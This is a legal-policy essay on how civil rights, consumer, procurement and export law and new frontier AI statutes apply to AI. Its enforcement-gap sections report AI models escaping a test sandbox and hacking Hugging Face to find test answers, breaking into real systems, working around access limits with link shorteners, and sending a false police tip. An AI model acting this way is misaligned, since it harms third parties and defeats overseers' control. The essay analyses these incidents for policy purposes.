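The FTC's main example is Colorado, which in 2024 passed a broad law requiring developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators later postponed the law's effective date from February to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI bias law, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a judge paused enforcement on 27 April at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general, who expected legislators to change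 the law. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

Colorado legislators introduced a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. From 1 January 2027, a company that uses such a tool must tell people so. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language. The person can then correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give their customers documentation that includes a tool's known limitations.

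The general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. Developers and their customers can still be liable under the state's older anti-discrimination laws, and a court will divide the fault between them. But a developer is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the definition of a covered technology if nobody markets or configures them for the decisions the law covers and their usage policies prohibit that use.

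The FTC published its proposal seven weeks after the governor signed the new act. The commission argued that the revised law raises similar concerns, because developers could still be liable when their customers' decisions have discriminatory results, and might quietly alter their models to avoid that liability.

This is a weak basis for preemption. Nothing in the new act requires a developer to change a model's answers. Under the FTC's theory, a developer that did change them could avoid deception by disclosing the change, which Colorado does not forbid. A company can therefore obey both laws, as Steptoe also concludes. The FTC would have to argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the FTC Act because the threat of liability makes secret changes more likely. But Title VII puts the same pressure on employers and, if Judge Lin's agency theory holds, on their software vendors. Section 5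 cannot preempt Title VII, which is also federal law, so it would be odd to read Section 5 as preempting Colorado's law for creating the same pressure.

Colorado and the federal government would also have companies disclose more. In Colorado, a company that fails to tell people about an automated decision commits a "deceptive trade practice". The FTC would call it deceptive to adjust a model without telling its users.

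### EPIC's reply and the statement's status

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked the commission to rescind the proposal. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that only Congress can override state AI laws, and that it has repeatedly declined to do so. It also argues that obeying a state law does not deceive anyone, because reasonable consumers expect companies to follow the law and not to discriminate. Finally, it argues that algorithmic discrimination is probably an unfair practice under Section 5, as the FTC's case against Rite Aid suggests.

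The second argument is the strongest. An employer that buys screening software presumably wants it to comply with discrimination law, so a developer that made it comply would meet the customer's expectations. The first argument partly misses the FTC's claim, which is that the 1938 statute preempts conflicting state laws and the policy statement only explains how. The third is less certain. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas rejected a similar theory when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to treat discrimination as unfair under its own statute.

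The digital-rights group EFF and its allies argued that the FTC would be judging which opinions are accurate, in violation of the First Amendment (EFF, 2026). The FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the amendment does not protect. MLex reports that some supporters of federal preemption also resisted the plan, either because they doubted it would work or because they feared for free speech.

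Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would not bind courts or suspend Colorado's act. It could still influence companies, because a national developer's lawyer has to consider an FTC investigation as well as a Colorado one.

Colorado's attorney general kept the January date in his draft rules of 6 October, but he has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind future enforcement, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. EPIC and two other consumer groups want stricter rules. Companies therefore have to plan around two informal statements,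 one federal and one from the state, and either could change with the next election.

### Too risky for the army, too powerful for foreigners

The Department of War excluded Anthropic because it considered the company's models too risky to use. This appears to contradict the Commerce Department's export order, which treated the models as too dangerous to share.

The findings are compatible if the first concerns the supplier and the second concerns the product. Suppose a company makes the best jet engine in the world but may refuse to supply parts for missions it dislikes. An air force could sensibly avoid depending on that company, while the government forbade the company to sell engines to a hostile country. Both arguments become stronger as the engine improves. On this reading, the Department of War feared that Anthropic would withhold Claude's abilities, and Commerce feared that the wrong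 people would obtain them.

The two departments had different users in mind, so their complaints about safeguards can also be reconciled. The Pentagon thought Claude's limits were too strict, while Commerce acted after researchers found a way around Fable 5's limits. Anthropic could in principle have offered the military a looser model and the public a stricter one. It already had a looser model, Mythos 5, for selected organisations.

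How well this explanation works depends on what the exclusion implied about Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit upheld it without finding bad intent, and a company that openly limits its product may be a poor supplier for a weapons programme and a good one for a bank. But the designation that Judge Lin set aside rested on the older statute about sabotage by "an adversary". That accusation is much harder to reconcile with Commerce's decision in June to let selected American institutions use Mythos 5, because officials who thought Anthropic might sabotage its customers would have had little reason to approve its most powerful model for them.

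The two actions would also be consistent if officials simply wanted to hurt the company, so consistency alone doesn't show that they acted lawfully. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the procurement dispute, but no court has examined the motive for the export order.

### A bias test and a neutrality clause

Suppose a vendor sells a résumé-ranking tool, built on a language model, to private employers and to a federal agency for its own hiring. Before release, the vendor tests whether the tool passes Black and white applicants at different rates. Title VII covers federal agencies as employers, and the test helps customers find an alternative with less disparate impact. But the vendor's federal contract may soon include GSA's neutrality clause, under which officials could object to a change made for the sake of diversity.

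Running the test changes no answers, so it is hard to see how the clause could forbid it. New York City's audit rule for hiring tools requires little more than testing. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but they do not have to change the tool.

The risk begins when the vendor acts on the results. If it retrains the model to rank more Black applicants highly, an official might say the vendor has encoded a partisan judgment. Choosing between two equally accurate models is easier to defend, because neither gives less truthful answers than the other.

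Disclosure solves part of the problem. The order behind the clause allows judgments that the user can readily see, and the FTC would accept an adjustment that the vendor clearly explained. But a vendor that announces it adjusted a model to narrow a racial gap gives rejected white applicants evidence that race influenced the result, which may help them sue under antidiscrimination law.

The Supreme Court dealt with a version of this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that this was intentional discrimination, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would expose it to disparate-impact liability. But it accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for people of every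 race. A vendor that compares models before release is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that rescores applicants afterwards. The Court was reconciling two parts of a single statute, however, and vendors have no comparable ruling on how the neutrality order fits with civil rights law.

### When overlap helps

Some scholars defend overlapping laws, or at least doubt that governments should try to eliminate them. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi observed that Congress often gives several agencies power over the same problem. They argued that merging the agencies would not remove the resulting difficulties, and that governments should coordinate the agencies better.

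One benefit of overlap is redundancy. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government can work like the backup parts engineers build into machines. If three enforcers each miss half of all violations, and their mistakes are independent, only one violation in eight will get past all three. But if all three follow the same instructions, they may miss the same half.

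All four federal agencies that made the 2023 pledge turned against disparate impact under President Trump, so they were poor backups for one another on algorithmic discrimination. State and private enforcers, who did not answer to him, were better backups. Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest while federal agencies were withdrawing, and private plaintiffs continued the Workday case.

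Overlap also lets states try different rules and learn from one another, as EPIC argues. This works only if a rule is in force long enough to produce results. Colorado replaced its first act before anyone could see whether it reduced discrimination, so other states learned more about the politics of such a law than about its effects.

Having several enforcers protects the public when one of them is captured by industry, short of money or wrong. It also means that a company can overturn one restriction and still be bound by another. Anthropic defeated one supply-chain designation in California but remained excluded under another that the D.C. Circuit upheld. Overlapping powers are most worrying when the same officials hold all of them and can use a second after losing in court over the first.

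Overlapping laws do the least harm when each sets a minimum, because a company that meets the strictest one meets them all. Colorado's legislators tried to arrange this for lenders by letting the refusal notice required by federal credit law replace the state notice, provided it also contains what Colorado requires. Overlap does more harm when one law requires more than another allows, or when the rules are so vague that nobody can tell whether they conflict. Vague rules hurt small companies most, since they can't afford lawyers in every state.

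Agencies can remove some conflicts by writing rules together. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration jointly issued standards for car emissions and fuel economy, so manufacturers could build one fleet that satisfied both. The FTC, the EEOC and GSA could similarly agree on what a vendor may do after its bias test finds a disparity.

A president can also make federal agencies consistent by ordering them to be, as Executive Order 14365 attempted for AI. This is quicker, but the agencies' positions may be less stable over time, because the next president can reverse them all at once. Joint regulations would last longer, since each agency would normally need a new rulemaking to reverse them.

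## Enforcement gaps: what the borrowed laws do not reach

Even rules that fit together perfectly may fail to stop a harm. An *enforcement gap* is harmful conduct that no rule covers, or that a rule covers but nobody detects, pursues or can remedy. More investigators won't help if nobody broke a rule, and a new statute won't help if officials have decided not to enforce it. This section therefore separates six kinds of gap that critics of AI policy often conflate.

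### Six kinds of gap

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them from attacking switched off. It ran them in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had apparently worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Existing laws against hacking cover the break-in, but no federal rule specified how secure OpenAI's sandbox had to be.

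**The rule applies only after harm.** Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition in 2020, but the FTC did not settle its case until December 2023. Such delays are common in consumer law. They are tolerable when a court can compensate the victim, but much less so when a model might help someone black out a city.

**The state lacks information, and sometimes the company does too.** In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. A contractor's error had connected the model to the internet, although Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a batch of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth case in August, dating from January. Anthropic then scanned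 roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If a developer took seven months to notice a break-in recorded in its own transcripts, an agency without those records has little chance of noticing one.

Outside investigators can help only as far as the company lets them. According to Mission Local, OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine 18 days of activity, although it had detected something irregular in May. The two organisations also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

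**The agencies lack staff.** The FTC's budget for the 2025 financial year was about $426 million, which also had to pay for its antitrust work. It began that year with 1,315 staff, and its chairman told Congress that he planned to cut that to about 1,100. The EEOC had $455 million and roughly 2,000 staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices exports from chips to machine tools, had $191 million and fewer than 600 staff, though the administration asked for about $300 million for 2026.

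The EEOC received 88,531 new charges of discrimination in the 2024 financial year and filed about 110 lawsuits, or about one for every 800 charges. Its whole budget came to about $5,100 per charge, which would not pay for a statistician to analyse one vendor's hiring software.

**The remedy does not fit the problem.** Commerce could forbid Anthropic to supply Fable 5 to foreigners, but export law gave it no power to order the better filter that eventually resolved the dispute. As a result, hundreds of millions of people lost the model for more than two weeks. The FTC's settlement with Rite Aid restricted the company's future conduct but compensated nobody.

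Some gaps arise because officials choose not to act. In September 2025 the EEOC gave its offices until the end of the month to close charges based only on disparate impact. Applicants could still sue, but they lost a free investigator who could demand an employer's records.

### The four regimes side by side

The table compares the four borrowed bodies of law. Consumer protection here includes state consumer statutes and product liability as well as Section 5.

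| | Civil rights | Consumer protection | Procurement | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A decision about people that treats or affects a protected group worse | A misleading claim, an unfair practice or a defective product | A government purchase, or a finding that a supplier is a security risk | Sending a controlled item abroad or to a foreign person, or a dangerous end use |
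| Whom it covers | Employers, lenders, landlords and, on one court's reasoning, their software vendors | Nearly every company that does business with the public | Companies that sell to the government, and their suppliers | Anyone who handles items subject to American export rules |
| Whether it acts before release | No | Rarely | Yes, but only for what the government buys | Yes, if a licence is needed |
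| What evidence the state obtains | Hiring or lending records, usually after a complaint | Internal documents, once officials open an investigation | Whatever the contract requires, such as test results | Licence applications and records of shipments |
| Who can sue | Federal and state officials, and the people affected | The FTC under Section 5; state officials, many consumers and injured people under state law | The government; excluded suppliers; whistleblowers, if a contractor defrauded the government | The government; companies can challenge an order, but on narrow grounds |

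Only procurement and export control can apply before an AI system is released. They depend on a sale to the government or a transfer abroad, which may never happen. The public has the strongest rights to sue under civil rights and consumer law, but those laws mostly apply only after someone has been harmed.

### A biased hiring tool

Suppose a vendor's software rejects older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones. Civil rights law covers this directly, and consumer law adds a deception claim if the vendor advertised the tool as free of bias. Procurement rules apply only if an agency buys the software, and export control does not apply.

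Most of these failures therefore come from not using the law. Three years after Derek Mobley sued Workday, the parties are still arguing about whether anyone can identify the applicants the software scored. The Uniform Guidelines already call for employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each race, sex and ethnic group. An agency that regularly demanded those records, and asked for ages too, would learn much more than a rejected applicant can. The EEOC is instead preparing to rescind the guidelines.

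### A powerful model that stays inside its developer

In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, its unreleased model, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI did so under its own policy, and no borrowed law would have stopped it from continuing that work.

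A developer could make the other choice and let thousands of copies of such a model write code on its internal network. The model screens no applicants, so civil rights law does not apply. Nobody has bought it, so there is no injured customer to bring a product liability claim, and a deception case would have to rest on a broken promise in the developer's published safety policy. The government isn't buying it either, so procurement rules don't apply. Export control comes closest to applying, because foreign engineers may work with the weights, but Commerce has deleted its listing for model weights and would have to send another letter like the one in June.

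The government also would not know. The reporting duty President Biden imposed would have required the company to tell the Commerce Department about the training run and the test results, but his successor revoked it. Officials can still request this information under the Defense Production Act, at least until 11 December, but they would have to know which company to ask and what to ask about. A California statute is one of the few American laws that deal with this case. It requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

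A company's internal use of a model can harm people outside it. The models that broke into Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released, and they were supposed to be running in isolation. This is the clearest example of conduct that no rule covers, because every trigger in the table requires the model, or a decision made with it, to reach someone outside the company first.

### A model whose weights anyone can download

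Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run the model privately and train away its refusals. Discrimination law still covers an employer who uses the model to screen applicants, and computer crime law still covers a criminal who uses it to write malicious code, but existing law is much harder to apply to the developer.

Export control normally exempts published software, and even the abandoned Diffusion Rule did not restrict open weights. Under consumer law, the FTC could pursue a developer that lied about its model's safety, but it would struggle to show that publishing the weights was unfair, because it must weigh the injury against the benefits to the many researchers and small companies that use open models. Procurement officials can refuse to buy products built on a particular model, but this does not affect copies that other people have.

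Finding an effective remedy is harder than finding a rule that applies. When Commerce restricted Fable 5, Anthropic could switch it off within hours because every copy ran on servers it controlled. A court could order the developer of an open model to take down the download page, but not to retrieve a million copies. Many of the leading open models also come from Chinese companies that sell little in the United States and could ignore an American judgment. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could write the same demonstration code that prompted the order against Fable 5.

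A law that let officials restrain developers before they publish a model could avoid this, but it would apply before anyone knows whether the model would do harm. None of the four regimes clearly gives officials that power. Whether they should have it depends on how dangerous open models become, and the case for restraint is weak as long as a model adds little to what people can already do.

### A model that acts on other people's systems

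Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes things Claude did to outside websites during tests and everyday work. It sorts them into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have submitted, worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect on the outside world and were much less serious than the four break-ins it had already disclosed.

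Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a tip form on the department's page about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details and sending anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. The site marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it.

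Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most disclosure laws count the deadline from the day a company discovers an incident, so a 15-day deadline of that kind would not have brought the notice forward. A duty to monitor what a model does on other people's sites might have led Anthropic to discover the tip sooner.

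### Whether any law required disclosure

No law appears to have required Anthropic to tell the police, the White House or the public. American breach-notification laws generally place the duty on the organisation that held the stolen personal data, which in the OpenAI case would have been Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that a state official said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" of California's reporting law for frontier developers, and the Philadelphia tip was far less serious. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September creates no legal duty, though ABC News reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

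Anthropic therefore disclosed more than it had to. It notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House and, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. But a company that reports voluntarily also decides what to leave out. Anthropic withheld most of the organisations' names, partly at their request, and gave less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but outsiders still can't check the judgment that the effects were minimal. The headlines that follow a disclosure also give other developers an incentive to stay quiet. KQED observed in July that the silence of several large developers did not prove their models had never escaped.

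The four regimes add little because nobody selected applicants, sold a product or exported a controlled item. The FTC could call careless testing unfair if it caused substantial injury. Such injury is arguable for Hugging Face but very hard to argue for a tip in a spam folder.

A fifth body of existing law, on computer crime, is more relevant. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI intended its models to leave the sandbox, since it had built the sandbox to hold them. Laws against false reports to the police pose the same difficulty because they generally require the person to know that the report is false. Kambli, Nieves and Torchinsky note in *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* that in June 2026 President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise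 cases against individuals who use AI to break into computers. That instruction fits people who use AI to commit crimes much better than developers whose models act without being instructed to.

Two lawsuits in California will test how far the state's law goes. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under a state statute that forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also relies on a state law in force since January that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

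The January law removes one defence, but the plaintiff, LASST, must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI can reply that it did not know its models had escaped. The irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May could weaken that reply, if OpenAI should have realised from it what its models were doing. LASST also owns none of the computers that the models broke into, so OpenAI will probably contest its right to sue.

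California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is in a stronger position because a state enforcer can sue without having suffered a loss. He sued on 16 November, four months after a dangerous model got out, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His allegation is about the testing itself, which no specific rule covered. If a judge accepts it, an old law will have created something like a duty to contain dangerous models.

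### The case for enforcing existing law

Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, argues in CircleID's *Rethinking AI Regulation* that law governs people rather than tools, and that existing laws should hold people who build or profit from AI responsible for the harm it does. He sees immunity as a bigger problem than missing rules. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and he says it now shields companies from liability for deepfakes, harassment and fraud. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, also want to repurpose existing regulation, arguing that "AI" is not one kind of technology and that a policy aimed at all of it will therefore fail.

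Many bodies could also enforce these laws. Kambli and colleagues, who advise companies, list the Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and congressional committees, and warn that a single complaint or whistleblower can lead several states to act against a company at once. In August 2025, a group of 44 attorneys general told AI companies they were ready to use their existing powers to protect children from chatbots.

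The argument holds for the hiring tool. The rule, the plaintiffs and the remedy all exist, and an agency with more statisticians and the will to use them could close most of the enforcement gap without action by Congress. The argument also holds for false advertising and for most people who misuse an open model, as long as officials can find them.

Enforcing existing law harder would only partly address the risks from models that act on other people's systems. Strict liability for every break-in would give developers a strong reason to build better sandboxes before any harm occurs. But the deterrent weakens when break-ins go undetected. If only one in three came to light, a developer facing a $30 million judgment for each one discovered would expect to pay $10 million per break-in, and might limit its spending on prevention accordingly. Strict liability would also give companies a new reason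 not to look too closely at their own transcripts, and harder enforcement of current law would not require them to look or to report what they found.

The argument fails for a model that its developer never releases, because officials have nothing to enforce until something goes wrong. Kurbalija's proposal on immunity does not help there, since Section 230 concerns other people's content and none of the four cases depends on it. A rule for this case could apply to any model that passes a stated test of its ability to attack computers, whatever anyone calls the technology. Luccioni and LaCroix's fair point about laws that try to cover all of "AI" would not apply to such a rule.

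Once a developer publishes a model's weights, stricter enforcement can't undo the publication. Officials can pursue, one at a time, the people who misuse the model, but some of those people will be anonymous, abroad or both.

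## New AI statutes and how much they borrow

California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes written for frontier developers. They apply even to a powerful model that its developer never releases, which older law barely covers. The European Union has included rules for such models in a much broader AI law, while Britain has so far relied on its existing regulators. Legislators borrowed heavily from older law in deciding whom the new statutes cover, what they require, who enforces them and what the penalties are.

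### Three states, nearly one law

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and to be able to shut the models down. A year later he signed SB 53, which a state Assembly committee called "much narrower" and focused on transparency.

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislators passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They repealed that text before it took effect. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now repeats long passages of California's statute and omits the ban. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the California and New York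 laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Whom it covers | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish risk assessments at release; report on risks from internal use | The same, plus registering with the state and paying fees | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
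| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration | Attorney general; the agency for registration |
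| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

All three states also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The statutes define a frontier model by the computing power used to train and later fine-tune it, not by what it can do. They also borrow their threshold, which President Biden's reporting order and the unenforced export rule had both used.

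The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) says that legislators burden harmless models if they define frontier AI too broadly and miss dangerous ones if they define it too narrowly. DeepSeek's V3, a strong Chinese model released in 2024, illustrates the second problem. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that its developer reported 2.788 million chip-hours of training. Even if every chip had run constantly at its theoretical peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, training would have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

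California's legislators expected their definition to become outdated, so they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. But only the legislature can change the threshold.

The revenue test creates another gap. A new laboratory can raise billions from investors before it earns anything. If it trains a model above the computing threshold, it must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents. But the penalty sections of all three statutes apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the laboratory would face no fine under them for failing to publish or report.

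### Making a safety promise binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

In a deception case, the FTC would have to show that a broken safety promise mattered to customers, but California's attorney general has to show only that the developer did not follow its framework. A developer can still weaken the framework but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

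None of the three states sets a safety level that models must reach. Suppose one developer's framework requires extra safeguards as soon as a model gives amateurs any useful help with a biological weapon, and another's requires them only when a model could guide an amateur through the whole process. Both comply if they follow their own rules, and the first faces a greater risk of a fine because it promised more.

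*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, defends the emphasis on disclosure. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The bills' history also favours this approach, at least politically. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds signs of a consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks, while California and New York both abandoned stricter rules.

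The R Street Institute, also a free-market group, put the RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy, complaining that the laws on the list bring heavy paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. The paperwork complaint is weak for companies that earn over $500 million, most of which published frameworks before any law required them. The complaint about unclear reporting is stronger, since a developer must decide within days whether a model's behaviour has "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe.

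### Where the parts came from

California legislators had used the publish-and-comply method before, in a 2003 law requiring commercial websites that collect personal information to post a conspicuous privacy policy and follow it. SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk uses language close to that of securities law, which lets companies sell risky shares if they describe the risks honestly.

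The frontier AI statutes in New York, Illinois and California borrow attorney general enforcement from consumer law, but not the private lawsuits that many consumer and civil rights statutes allow. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Private plaintiffs kept bringing disparate-impact claims when federal agencies abandoned them. If a state's attorney general loses interest in frontier AI, nobody else can seek these fines.

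California put its whistleblower rules in a new chapter of its Labor Code, and employees can report through an existing state hotline. The rules cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and protect them when they report a serious danger to the public even if no law has been broken. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors that the firm presents as Illinois's advance on California. SB 53 also gives employees a protection in court that Illinois's act lacks. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

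New York borrowed from financial supervision. The Department of Financial Services already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, and since 2017 it has required them to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. Its new AI office will charge large frontier developers in the same way and apply the same reporting deadline. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names its main owners. This is registration rather than licensing, because the office cannot refuse a developer that files correctly and pays, but it can add reporting requirements by regulation.

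The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* borrows its audit requirement from accounting. From 2028, an outside auditor must examine each large developer every year following "generally accepted auditing standards", the name American accountants use for their rules for checking financial statements. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and may not have a financial interest in the company or charge a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

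A financial auditor checks a company's books against detailed accounting rules that the company did not write, but an auditor in Illinois will mainly check an AI developer's conduct against the developer's own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to run a test for biological weapons, the auditor can look for records of the test but has no official standard for judging its quality. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as public companies do. Congress created a board to inspect public companies' auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, but Illinois has not created one for AI auditors. Even state officials can see the audit report only with the developer's redactions.

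The audits may still matter beyond Illinois, because the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to meet the strictest common standard wherever they operate. That could make the three state laws a de facto national standard. A later federal law could override them, or complying with it could satisfy them under terms the states have already written. California and New York would accept an equivalent federal rule only for incident reports. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rules also required independent audits. California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, which adds to the federal government's power as a buyer.

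### Catastrophe as a legal category

The three statutes regulate a new kind of risk. They define a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

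A developer must assess and report the risk of a dangerous model even if it uses the model only on its own network and no customer, rejected applicant or foreign buyer is involved.

The duty to report incidents is much more traditional, because most of it depends on harm. A *critical safety incident* is one of four events: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and a person dies or is injured as a result; a catastrophic risk comes true; a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured; or a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

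The break-in at Hugging Face, which caused no physical injury, fell below California's threshold. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied either. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, these provisions would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was injured or a catastrophe followed. The definition of an incident therefore matters more than the length of the deadline.

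Only California's act has been in force long enough for anyone to have violated it. When the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, his case centred on inadequate safeguards during testing, not on a late report. Small penalties may also limit what the statutes can achieve, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

### Europe's product law and the model that did not fit

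Since the 1980s, European legislators have regulated goods such as toys, machinery and lifts by setting general safety requirements in law and leaving the technical details to private standards bodies. A manufacturer carries out a *conformity assessment* to check that its product meets the requirements, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Products that follow the official standards are presumed to meet the requirements. The riskiest products need a check by an outside body. National *market surveillance* authorities inspect goods on sale and can order unsafe ones off the market.

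The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies this method to "high-risk" AI systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and allow for human oversight. In most cases it then certifies its own compliance. These duties apply before the first sale, whereas Derek Mobley could sue over Workday's software only after employers had rejected him. But self-certification is a limited check, and regulators will usually examine a system closely only after something has gone wrong.

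The borrowed method also delayed the law. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the standards bodies fell behind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Regulation 2026/1744 has since revised the schedule for several high-risk obligations. The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025.

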